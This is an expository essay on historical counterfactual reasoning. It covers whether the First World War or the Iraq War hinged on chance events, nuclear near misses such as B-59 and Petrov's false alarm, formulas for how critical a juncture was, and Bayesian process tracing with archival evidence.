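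The arithmetic applies to a particular alternative and doesn't show that the actual outcome was inevitable. There may be a hundred other ways history could have gone, each improbable, that together were more likely than what happened. Lebow therefore asks writers to say whether they are predicting one specific world, a group of similar worlds, or any world without the actual outcome. "No general war in 1914" is a claim of the last kind and needs few steps, while "a peaceful European federation by 1950" needs many.

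Over a long time span, there are also more opportunities for events to return to their old course. Levy calls a development that returns them to it a redirecting counterfactual. Geoffrey Parker thinks the Armada could have succeeded, but he and his fellow historian Colin Martin argue that the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, because Philip II's successor was much less capable and would have struggled to hold an overextended empire.

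The replacement may also be deliberate. In February 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, used the attack to urge President Johnson to bomb North Vietnam. Bundy later compared Pleikus to streetcars: "if you miss one, another will come along shortly". On this view, the escalation would have come only slightly later without the attack, because Washington was waiting for a pretext. The central question about 1914 is also whether another pretext would soon have come along.

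### 1914 without the assassination

The antecedent requires very little change to what happened, since the archduke would have lived if his driver had known the route. On the morning of 28 June a first assassin threw a bomb, which bounced off the archduke's car and exploded under the next one. After a ceremony at the city hall, the archduke insisted on visiting an officer whom the bomb had wounded. The leading car took a wrong turn, and the archduke's driver had started to follow when General Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, ordered him to stop and back up. Princip was standing at that corner. A policeman reached for his hand, an accomplice hit the policeman, and Princip fired twice.

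What would have followed is harder to establish. In his chapter of a collection by Goertz and Levy (2005), *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, Lebow argues that the murders changed the situation in Vienna and Berlin in six ways, all of them probably necessary for war:

- Austrian leaders came to believe that they had to respond with force or invite further challenges.
- Both emperors were shocked and became more willing to take drastic action.
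- Vienna lost its main advocate of peace, because Franz Ferdinand had expected a war with Serbia to bring in Russia.
- The German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, may have decided only then that war was worth risking.
- The German Social Democrats, whose support he thought essential, could see Germany as an innocent party facing Russian aggression.
- The Kaiser and the chancellor could approach war in small steps while believing that others were responsible for it.

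The historian Samuel Williamson helps to separate these effects by imagining that the attack had killed Potiorek and spared Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Austria would still have suffered an outrage, but it would have lost a supporter of war and kept an opponent of it. Franz Ferdinand and the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, would both have urged restraint, and the emperor would probably have listened. If this is right, it mattered whom the terrorists killed, and not every provocation would have led to war.

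Lebow then looks for another route to war and finds none likely. Britain was preoccupied with Ireland, France was on the defensive, and Russia did not want a war. Germany's generals wanted one because their plan for a war on two fronts required them to defeat France before Russia could mobilise fully, and Russia's new railways were making that impossible. Lebow argues that by 1917 Germany would have had to adopt a defensive strategy, and a later crisis would have been less dangerous.

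Levy finds this picture of 1917 quite plausible, but sees that plausibility as its weakness because German leaders could foresee the same future. If fear of Russia's growing strength made them willing to fight in 1914, it would have made them more willing in 1915 or 1916, and they would have looked for another pretext. This is a redirecting counterfactual, and Levy considers it the more likely course.

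Levy's argument fits the generals, who had been pressing for war for years, but it fits the civilians less well. German chancellors had rejected the army's demands for war in 1905 and 1912, and in February 1913 even the chief of staff warned his Austrian counterpart that the German public would not support a war that Austria had provoked. A manufactured pretext would have had to convince the Social Democrats as well as the Kaiser. Lebow's claim that there would have been no war in the summer of 1914 therefore passes the tests comfortably. His claim about the following three years is much less secure, because it depends on German leaders letting their opportunity pass.

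The political scientist William Thompson, who also contributes to Goertz and Levy's collection, doubts that anyone can settle the dispute from a single case. He argues that scholars should study the underlying conditions if suitable triggers are common and interchangeable, and the trigger itself if the right one is rare.

### Starting from peace

Schroeder thought that the usual method was badly suited to large questions, because a major change makes everything afterwards impossible to work out and a minor one explains too little. For example, he argued that nobody could say what would have followed if Napoleon had died in the war of 1798–1801, but that the war would have ended in much the same way if Napoleon had only lost the battle of Marengo, as he nearly did. Levy replies that Schroeder underestimates how often small events have large effects that historians can trace, at least for a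 while.

Europe's great powers had not fought one another since 1871, and there had been no general war since 1815. Schroeder argued that such a long peace must have had causes. In his chapter for Goertz and Levy, he therefore reverses the question. He starts with continued peace in 1914 as the outcome and works backwards, asking what governments would have had to do to preserve it and whether they could have done it.

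Schroeder answers that the necessary actions were physically and politically possible but had become unthinkable to the people who would have had to take them. He compares the situation to driving an old car with faulty brakes and steering down a steep mountain road. A crash isn't certain at the top, but if the driver ignores the danger and takes none of the many precautions needed, a point comes when nothing can prevent it. Schroeder can therefore accept that chance played a large part in the events at Sarajevo. In *Prudence vs Recklessness* (Schroeder, 2025), he adds that the real debate is about what lay behind the crisis, not who or what set it off.

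The reversed method has a clear advantage because Schroeder asks how many dangers there were, whereas Lebow removes one danger and has to argue that no other would have taken its place. But Schroeder's conclusion depends on the word "unthinkable", and it is easy to call an action unthinkable because nobody took it. The claim needs evidence from before the outcome, and some of that evidence is awkward for him. Crises in 1912 and 1913 also threatened to bring Austria into a Balkan war, and Germany supported diplomatic solutions to both. Unless Schroeder can show that governments could no longer do in 1914 what they could still do in 1913, for reasons other than the assassination itself, his argument supports Lebow's.

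### President Gore and Iraq

Al Gore would have become president if a few Florida ballots had been different, which is as small a change as avoiding the wrong turn in Sarajevo that preceded Franz Ferdinand's assassination. People who assume that Gore would not have invaded Iraq attribute the war to George W. Bush's beliefs and personality. That claim also depends on Gore's beliefs, but Levy observes that few of those who debated Bush's role examined them.

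Harvey studied Gore's views and personality, the likely members of his administration, public opinion, the failures of American intelligence, and how Gore would probably have dealt with Saddam Hussein and allied governments. He accepted the minimal rewrite of history that makes Gore president, but argued that the side effects of this change would probably have been too weak to prevent the Iraq War.

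Levy describes Harvey's analysis as widely praised but contested. The most obvious evidence against it is Gore's speech in San Francisco in September 2002, in which he warned that the administration's course on Iraq could damage the fight against terrorism. But he also called Iraq a serious threat and favoured an international coalition to deprive Saddam of weapons of mass destruction, so the speech offers evidence for both sides. A politician out of office also faces different pressures from a president. Elizabeth Saunders's research on American interventions gives a more general reason for doubt. When Lyndon Johnson replaced Kennedy in 1963, little else changed at first, but Johnson saw foreign threats differently. If a change of leader can have that effect, Harvey cannot assume that Gore would have interpreted the same intelligence the way Bush did.

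The flawed intelligence would explain why any president might have believed that Iraq had forbidden weapons, but not why he would have chosen to invade instead of continuing with inspections. Harvey's case is therefore stronger for the broad outcome of a serious confrontation with Iraq, which might have led to fighting, than for the invasion of March 2003.

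## What does a near miss show, and how can the weight of a choice be measured?

A near miss is an outcome that almost happened, or a change that people seriously considered and narrowly rejected. Near misses take little imagination, and they are often better recorded than other counterfactuals, since committees keep minutes of the proposals they turn down and officers remember the orders they nearly gave. But they are easy to overlook because they leave things looking much as they did before.

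### Crises that changed nothing

Political scientists who study lasting institutions usually start with a change and trace it back to its origin. Capoccia and Kelemen accept this method but argue that studying only changes produces a biased sample. Suppose a researcher who wants to know why democracies collapse looks only at collapses and finds a deep economic slump before each one. The slump will seem decisive, but other democracies may have survived equally deep slumps, and the researcher won't learn what saved them.

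Those survivals are negative cases, in which the outcome was possible but didn't occur. They can still be critical junctures, because Capoccia and Kelemen's definition does not require change.

Capoccia's 2005 book compares interwar European democracies that broke down with others that came through a crisis, and finds that a few decisions by governing politicians did much to save the survivors. In Finland, one of the survivors, armed supporters of the far-right Lapua Movement gathered at Mäntsälä in 1932. President Svinhufvud, who had won office with the movement's help, told them over the radio to go home, and the rising collapsed. In Belgium, Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland ran against the fascist leader Léon Degrelle in a Brussels by-election in 1937. The main parties united behind van Zeeland, who won about three-quarters of the vote. Neither country changed its form of government, so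 a list of regime changes would leave out both.

Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge that the cases in these comparisons may not be independent, because politicians learn from earlier crises elsewhere. Belgians in 1937 had already seen what happened in Germany in 1933, so Belgium's survival may partly reflect Germany's collapse.

Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter, extends the argument to reforms that narrowly failed. Politicians may try and fail to create a new institution even when social and economic conditions favour it. A theory based only on those conditions would wrongly predict success. His example comes from the United States, where the political scientist Stephen Skowronek argued that presidents who take office opposed to a weakened political order can rebuild politics around a new majority. Curt Nicholls and Adam Myers found that some presidents had this opportunity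 and failed to use it. The rebuilding might still happen, but much more slowly, so the missed opportunity affected the timing of the change more than its eventual result.

### Testing a claimed near miss

Anyone on the losing side of an argument can say that they almost won. Capoccia asks historians to establish who the main decision-makers were, which options they really had, how close they came to choosing differently, and what would probably have resulted. A claimed near miss should therefore have good answers to four questions:

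- Who favoured the alternative, and could they have brought it about?
- What blocked it?
- How small a change would have removed the obstacle?
- What would have followed?

Strong public demand for a change does not by itself show that the change nearly happened. Capoccia cites Thomas Ertman's study of the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the British electorate. People had called for parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, more loudly in hard times and less in wartime, but reform came only through a series of political decisions between 1827 and 1835. An earlier decade of discontent counts as a near miss only if somebody with enough votes in Parliament came close to acting on it.

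The answer to the last question depends partly on how long the new arrangement would have lasted. In countries where governments rewrite or ignore their own rules every few years, a law that failed by one vote might soon have disappeared even if it had passed.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down and the heat was almost unbearable. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky concluded that war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

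If Orlov is right, this near miss easily passes most of the test. The man who favoured firing commanded the boat, and his colleague Arkhipov persuaded him not to. Four submarines had sailed together for Cuba, and Arkhipov could have travelled on another one.

But Orlov told his story publicly about forty years later, and other veterans of the voyage have doubted that Savitsky meant to fire. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it, shining searchlights and firing guns, which a captain could have mistaken for an attack. Accounts also differ about whose consent Savitsky needed.

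The consequences are harder still to judge. A nuclear explosion among American warships would have put Kennedy under enormous pressure to retaliate, but he and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out of the crisis by then. The B-59 incident is good evidence that a nuclear weapon almost went off at sea, but weaker evidence that the superpowers almost went to nuclear war.

### Petrov's false alarm

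Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when the computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarms.

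Nobody in the bunker wanted a nuclear attack, but the alternative required only that Petrov report the launches as real. He came close to doing so, since he later put the odds that the alarm was genuine at about even. He also thought that his colleagues, who unlike him had only a military education, would have reported an attack, so by his account a change as small as a different duty roster would have been enough.

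However, Petrov could not launch anything. His report would have gone to senior commanders and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, while radar operators waited to see whether any missiles came over the horizon. When Petrov received an award at the United Nations in 2006, Russia's mission there insisted that nobody would have ordered a nuclear strike on the evidence of a single warning system. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought that by 1983 the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, which supports Blair's view of the mood in Moscow. Even so, a Soviet strike would have required several other people to make mistakes within minutes. Petrov came very close to choosing differently, but nobody has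 shown that the peace depended on his choice.

### Luck or working safeguards?

Every near miss contains both a failure and something that stopped it, so people can cite the same incidents as proof of danger or of safety, and their theories influence which they see. Counting the incidents doesn't settle the matter. Suppose there have been twenty serious nuclear close calls, each with the same independent chance of ending in war. The chance of avoiding war in all twenty would be about 1 per cent if that risk were 20 per cent (0.8²⁰), 36 per cent if it were 5 per cent, and 82 per cent if it were 1 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against the 20 per cent figure, but it does little to distinguish 5 per cent from 1 per cent, although one risk is five times the other.

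Capoccia could compare democracies that survived with democracies that fell, but researchers who study nuclear close calls have only cases in which disaster was avoided. This bias is the opposite of the one Capoccia and Kelemen warned about, and it is just as serious.

The details of each incident are more informative than the total, because a few incidents resolved by chance are more worrying than many caught by a planned check. In November 1979 computers at the North American air defence headquarters displayed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and stood down. The command then moved its software tests to a separate site. The following June a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and the same check exposed it. The two errors had different causes, but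 a planned procedure caught both, as a working safeguard should. On B-59, by contrast, the outcome depended, by Orlov's account, on which officer happened to be aboard.

### The criticalness score

Historians often have to compare turning points, such as a decision years before an outcome and another on its eve. Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a formula for how "critical" a juncture was:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

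P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator is the rise in probability. The denominator equals one if the outcome has become certain and is larger if it is less certain, so a juncture scores higher if it leaves little to be decided later. The last term raises the score of short junctures whose outcomes come long afterwards. Its logarithm keeps very old events from scoring highest on age alone.

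Capoccia and Kelemen contrast a decision taken years ahead that raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6 with one taken hours ahead that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. Before multiplying by the time factor, the early decision scores 0.5 ÷ 1.51, or about 0.33, and the late one 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.05. If the early juncture lasted a month and came ten years before the outcome, its time factor is ln 120, or 4.8, and its total is about 1.6. A one-hour decision taken six hours before the outcome has a time factor of 1.8 and a total of about 0.09. The late decision scores lower partly because most of the uncertainty had gone by then.

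The formula covers near misses because it uses the lowest probability during the juncture, not just the probability before it. For example, a democracy's chance of survival might drop from 0.95 to 0.4 in a crisis and then return to 0.95. Comparing before and after would show no change, but the formula gives 0.55 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.52 before the time factor is applied, which is higher than the score for the early decision in the last example.

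The score is still sensitive to choices that the historian has to make. Capoccia and Kelemen apply their approach to January 1933, using Henry Ashby Turner's study of the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. Turner argued that about a dozen men decided the matter and could have produced a military government instead. Capoccia and Kelemen compare the one-month juncture with the twelve years that the regime lasted, which would give a score of about 3.1 if these men raised the probability of a Nazi dictatorship from 0.2 to 0.9. But their formula uses the time until the outcome, not how long it lasted. Hitler had completed his dictatorship by August 1934, and counting only the eighteen months until then reduces the score to about 1.8. Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge that the score breaks down if an outcome follows immediately, because the logarithm has no finite value.

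The formula also doesn't measure whether the outcome was important or identify what raised its probability. A lucky change in the weather scores the same as a brave decision. Nobody can measure the probabilities, and Capoccia and Kelemen call it "obviously problematic" to attach precise probabilities to historical explanations. They offer the formula as a heuristic for making explicit what rival historians are already arguing about, not as a way to calculate scores.

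They use it that way to compare two steps towards a near-federal legal order in Europe. The Treaty of Rome let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested the provision, and no government foresaw its effects. In 1963 and 1964, the court ruled that European law gave individuals rights in national courts and overrode national laws. Capoccia and Kelemen rank the treaty provision well above the rulings, even though later developments required both. Their argument, which would be just as persuasive without an equation, is that the court had always wanted more authority and received a steady flow of cases, so it might well have made the rulings later if it had not made them then.

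### Significance, persistence and contingency

A measure of how much a choice mattered arguably ought to include how good or bad the result was. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, divide the value that an event adds to the world into three factors:

- **Persistence** is how long a state of affairs lasts, given the event.
- **Contingency** is the share of that time which would not have occurred without the event.
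- **Significance** is the average value of the state of affairs during the extra time.

In their example, a state of affairs is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event it would exist only in the second and third periods, and with the event it exists in all four. Its persistence is 4, its contingency is ½, and its significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Multiplying these gives 9, the total value of the two periods the event adds.

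MacAskill and colleagues also describe a version in which contingency is the share of the total value, rather than of the time, that is due to the event. In the same example, contingency is then 9 ÷ 15, or 60 per cent instead of 50. The significance changes to match, so the product is still 9. They don't insist on either version, so calling an event "60 per cent contingent" is ambiguous unless the version is specified.

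Unlike the criticalness score, this framework distinguishes delay from prevention. Suppose a campaign ends an injustice for 1,000 years. If the injustice would otherwise have ended a century later, the contingency is 0.1, and if it would never have ended, the contingency is 1. When the historian is unsure, the framework uses expected durations. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the injustice would have been absent for an expected 450 of those 1,000 years without the campaign, so the contingency is 550 ÷ 1,000, or 0.55.

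### Would slavery have ended anyway?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill applied these ideas to abolition and argued that it was not bound to happen. Britain, then a leading slave-trading power, abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, after a campaign that began in the late 1780s.

The main rival explanation is economic. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) traces it to Eric Williams, a historian and later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, though the claim about ideas lasted longer. According to the *End Notes* of What We Owe The Future, British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06,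 and British consumers paid 48 per cent more for sugar in the first four years after emancipation than in the last four years of slavery.

Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian MacAskill relies on most, told the podcast of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slave traders or slaveholding societies that simply decided they had had enough. He thinks abolition was very unlikely, but adds that nobody can prove or disprove this. The economic evidence shows that slavery was not dying out on its own in 1807, but it can't show what would have happened by 1950. Abolition spread around the world in a single wave, so there is no independent second case for comparison.

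Wyman-McCarthy also says that MacAskill and Brown locate the contingency differently, with Brown stressing the moment and MacAskill the choices of activists. Brown argues that losing the American colonies made Britons unusually willing to reconsider the morals of their empire, and gave groups such as Quakers and Evangelicals their own reasons to take up the cause. In the framework, the loss of the colonies and the activists' choices are separate events, each with its own contingency. Equally determined campaigners might have failed if Britain had kept America.

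Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that MacAskill credits moral change and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slaveowners. Parliament paid the planters £20 million in compensation, and MacAskill's own notes accept that slave revolts in Haiti, Demerara and Jamaica strengthened the British movement. The objection is a fair criticism of his emphasis, but the campaigners' contingency could still be high. If abolition required campaigners, rebels and compensation, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so each has a contingency close to 1. These contingencies can add up to more than 1 because they are not shares of the credit.

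Abolition also shows how far the two measures can diverge. If the juncture ran from 1787 to 1833, the criticalness score compares 46 years of campaigning with the 193 years since. This gives a time factor of only 1.4, against 5.0 for the twelve-year Nazi regime. Capoccia and Kelemen intended longer junctures to score lower, because they doubt that people remain free to choose for decades at a time. The length of the campaign is irrelevant to MacAskill's question about lasting value.

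His own estimate is very wide. He imagines rerunning history many times and thinks it more likely than not that, in somewhere between ten and ninety of the reruns, at least 1 per cent of humanity would still be enslaved at today's level of technology. The threshold is also low, since What We Owe The Future puts forced labour and forced marriage today at about 0.5 per cent of the world's population. A world with twice as many victims as the real one could count as one in which slavery survived, so his claim is much weaker than saying that plantations and slave markets would still be legal.

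## What can documents show about whether a choice mattered?

Whether Arkhipov calmed his captain, and whether campaigners persuaded Parliament to end slavery, are questions about the steps between a cause and its outcome. Process tracing answers such questions with evidence from within a single case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps to tell one explanation from another. The work has four steps:

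1. State the rival explanations.
2. List the traces that each would have left if it were true.
3. Search for those traces, including any that would embarrass the favoured explanation.
4. Adjust confidence in each explanation to fit what the search finds.

One explanation can fit the documents well while another fits them better, but researchers often don't test rival explanations. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, reviewed 56 relevant articles in two leading journals of environmental politics. Only ten made some effort to test rival explanations against concrete evidence, and none assessed which explanation made the evidence more likely.

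The rival explanations also have to be specific. Suppose detectives find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. Fairfield and Charman (2017) point out in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* that nobody can say how likely this would be if the suspect were merely "not guilty". The glove would be an odd coincidence if the real killer were a stranger, but no surprise if the killer were a bitter former spouse who wanted to frame the suspect.

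### The four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four tests. Collier defines them by whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient, both or neither.

| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Slightly strengthens the hypothesis | Slightly weakens it |
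| Hoop | Yes | No | Keeps the hypothesis in play | Eliminates it |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Confirms the hypothesis | Somewhat weakens it |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Confirms it and eliminates its rivals | Eliminates it |

Collier illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head. The stable dog did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the visitor. This is straw-in-the-wind evidence that Straker himself took the horse. Someone had also drugged the stable boy with opium, using a curry to hide the taste, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that evening. The curry is smoking-gun evidence for the hypothesis that the plot began in the household. It also provides a hoop test, which the main suspect, an outsider called Simpson, fails.

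No single clue in the story is doubly decisive. Holmes rules out Simpson and suicide, then uses several weaker clues to conclude that the horse kicked Straker. Elimination works for Holmes because the list of suspects is short and complete. Historians seldom have such a list, so the explanation left after they rule out the others may still be wrong, because nobody may have thought of the right one.

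The category a piece of evidence belongs to depends on the circumstances. The surgical knife Straker was carrying is a smoking gun for his plan to injure the horse if such knives were extraordinary, but a straw in the wind if they were only unusual. Mahoney notes more generally that hoop and smoking gun tests become straws in the wind when there is considerable doubt about them.

### Bayes' rule

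Since most historical evidence falls somewhere between these types, several methodologists prefer to treat its strength as a matter of degree. They use Bayes' rule, which has a simple form for comparing two explanations:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how much more plausible one explanation was than the other before the new evidence, and the posterior odds measure this afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to estimate this ratio by imagining themselves in a world where the first explanation is true, then in one where the second is true, and asking how surprising the evidence would be in each.

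The four tests are then special cases. In a hoop test, the evidence is almost certain to exist if the hypothesis is true. In a smoking gun test, it is almost certain not to exist if the hypothesis is false. The political scientist Andrew Bennett illustrated a smoking gun with evidence that had a 20 per cent chance of appearing if the hypothesis was true and a 5 per cent chance if it was false, a ratio of 4. This evidence would raise someone's confidence in the hypothesis from 40 per cent (odds of 2 to 3) to about 73 per cent (odds of 8 to 3). Fairfield and Charman think this is too weak to count as a smoking gun. They measure evidence in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so that they can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. Bennett's example is 6 decibels, and they would reserve "decisive" for about 30, a ratio of 1,000.

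Humphreys and Jacobs stress in the supplementary materials to *Mixing Methods* (2015) that the starting odds matter as much as the test. Suppose a historian is 95 per cent confident of a hypothesis and looks for a letter that had a 90 per cent chance of being found if the hypothesis is true and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. If the letter isn't there, the historian's confidence should drop only to about 79 per cent, so failing a hoop test of this strength weakens a well-supported hypothesis without eliminating it.

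### The minister and the railway gauge

Imagine a country that built its first railway to the standard gauge, the distance between the rails used by its neighbour, instead of a broader one. The minister of works signed the order. His admirers credit him with the choice, while sceptics reply that the railway's engineers would have imposed the same gauge anyway. There are three possibilities to compare:

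- **Decisive choice:** the minister chose the gauge, and the engineers would otherwise have built a broad one.
- **Backup:** the minister chose the gauge, but the engineers would have imposed the same one if he had not.
- **Rubber stamp:** the engineers settled the matter, and the minister signed what they gave him.

A historian with no reason to prefer any of these gives each a one-in-three chance, then finds two documents. One is a private memo, written before the engineers reported, in which the minister tells his deputy that he has settled on the standard gauge so that trains can cross the border. The other is the minutes of the engineers' committee from two months earlier, which record a five-to-two vote for the broad gauge. The probabilities below are invented.

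| | Decisive choice | Backup | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of such a memo | 40% | 40% | 4% |
| After the memo | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Chance of such minutes | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| After the memo and the minutes | 85% | 14% | under 1% |

The memo makes a rubber stamp ten times less likely relative to either alternative, so the historian can now be about 95 per cent sure that the minister really chose. But the odds between a decisive choice and a backup are still even, because a minister with his own reasons would have written the same memo whatever the engineers wanted. The minutes shift those odds to 6 to 1 in favour of a decisive choice. Some doubt remains because the engineers might have changed their minds once they saw the cost of a wider track.

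Suppose the committee had voted for the standard gauge instead, and that such a vote had a 10 per cent chance under a decisive choice and a 60 per cent chance under each of the other explanations. The backup would be the most likely explanation, at 79 per cent, and the probability of a decisive choice would be only 13 per cent. The memo would still be genuine, and the minister would still have played a real part in events.

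### Evidence about the path not taken

Process tracing, which uses evidence about how an outcome came about, can show that a choice had an effect. Its main limit is that it cannot show that a backup cause would have failed to produce the same outcome without that choice. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, traces a sequence of events from the Cuban missile crisis and warns that the sequence alone does not show that the crisis prevented war. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED, likewise warns that the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect.

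When a cause and an outcome are both present, Humphreys and Jacobs distinguish cases in which the cause made the difference from cases "destined" to have the outcome regardless. An authoritarian government that fell after an economic crisis, for example, may have been about to fall anyway. A clue is useful only if it is more common in one kind of case than in the other. In one of their illustrations, the two kinds are equally likely at the start, and the clue has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a destined case. They have no idea how often it appears when the cause made the difference, so they treat every frequency as equally likely, which averages 50 per cent. Finding the clue therefore gives odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83 per cent, that the cause mattered. The 10 per cent is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe which cases were destined and count the clues in them.

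Historians therefore have to investigate the backup directly, as if it were a second case. For the railway, they would want to know about:

- **Plans:** whether the engineers had drawings, specifications or locomotive orders for the standard gauge before they heard of the minister's decision.
- **Money and authority:** whether the engineers' budget covered that gauge, and whether they could have imposed it without the minister's signature.
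- **Votes:** how many of them supported it, how firmly, and who could have blocked them.
- **Earlier attempts:** what happened on previous occasions when no minister intervened.

Earlier attempts at a reform can help show whether a later choice mattered, as in Fairfield's research on a tax reform in Chile. In 2005 the right-wing opposition accepted the abolition of a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield argues that the president had trapped the opposition during an election campaign. After its candidate complained about inequality, the president publicly challenged the opposition to prove its concern by supporting the reform. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had discussed abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted.

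Fairfield and Charman rate this testimony at 30 decibels against the rival theory that Chile's consensual party system produced the agreement, because the same party system had failed to produce one before. They give it only 3 decibels, a ratio of 2, against the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less money at stake by 2005. The earlier failures are strong evidence against a backup cause that had been present all along, but weak evidence against one that was still gaining strength. If the subsidy was becoming worth less to the wealthy, the reform might have passed in 2007 without any challenge from the president.

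Pre-emption can also prevent a backup from leaving evidence. The second assassin at the parade lowers his gun when the first one fires, and engineers who learn that the minister has chosen their preferred gauge have no reason to draft a protest or cost an alternative. Papers from before the decision became known are therefore the most valuable. Evidence against one backup does not rule out the others. The minutes concern only the engineers, so a historian would still have to ask what the treasury, the neighbouring country or the next minister would have done.

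### Witnesses with something to gain

People who took part in a decision often exaggerate their own importance. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this person said X" rather than as X, and asking how likely the person would be to say it under each explanation. In their example, a president's close adviser tells a researcher that Congress passed a pension reform because the president had won over the public. The adviser has little reason to hide this if it is true, but would also have an excellent reason to say it if the president's chief of staff had in fact bribed members of Congress. Some methodologists give each source a fixed reliability score, but a witness may be honest if one explanation is true and have a motive to lie if another is.

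Suppose the minister of works writes in his memoirs that the engineers would have built the broad gauge if he had not stopped them. He might have an 80 per cent chance of writing this if it were true and a 60 per cent chance if it were false. That ratio is only 4 to 3, so the claim is weak evidence. Now suppose the chief engineer, who publicly fought the minister over the gauge, admits in a private letter that he would have built the standard gauge himself. His admission deserves far more weight because it goes against his own interest.

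Fairfield and Charman arguably give too much weight to such testimony in their Chilean case. The former president told Fairfield that the subsidy "never would have been eliminated" if he had not taken his opponent at his word, and a finance ministry official gave a similar account. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that both men had reason to flatter the government whether or not their accounts were true, but still rate the two statements together at 10 decibels, a ratio of 10, because they trust these informants' knowledge and sincerity. A reader who has never met the two men could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

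They combine the two statements into one piece of evidence, since a president and his officials would have discussed the matter and formed a shared view. Counting such sources separately is a common mistake. If a biographer took the story of the gauge from the minister's memoirs, the biography adds almost no evidence beyond the memoirs.

### Missing papers

An archive can mislead even if its documents were written honestly. Governments keep more paper about the policies they adopted than about those they dropped, so the records are usually biased towards the chosen policy over the alternatives. People may also choose what survives, as Stresemann's secretary did when he published a selection of the foreign minister's papers. Historians can best guard against these biases by consulting collections whose keepers had different interests, such as those of the opposition, contractors and foreign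 embassies.

In October 1956, for example, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed at Sèvres, near Paris, that Israel would attack Egypt to give Britain and France a pretext to intervene. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had Britain's copy of the agreement destroyed, and in December he told Parliament that there had been no foreknowledge of the attack. Israel kept its copy, but a historian who searched only in London would not have found one and might have wrongly concluded that there was no agreement.

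The absence of a document can be evidence, depending on how likely the document was to be written and to survive. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that engineers who intended to build the standard gauge would have made drawings, and a 90 per cent chance that the drawings would have survived in a well-kept archive. A thorough search would then find nothing 28 per cent of the time if the engineers had such a plan, and every time if they did not. Finding nothing is therefore evidence against the plan, because it is about 3.6 times as likely without a plan as with one. If a fire had destroyed most of the archive and cut the chance of survival to 20 per cent, it would be only about 1.2 times as likely. Eden had tried to remove the Sèvres agreement from the British record, so finding no trace of an agreement in the British files was almost as likely if there was a secret agreement as if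 there was none.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning these probabilities is always somewhat arbitrary. In physics, a theory and a description of the instrument determine how likely each reading is, but nothing comparable determines how likely a minister was to write a memo. They warn that using numbers may hide vagueness behind "false precision", and that small changes can reverse the result when the evidence is mixed. The method is also laborious. Their analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others.

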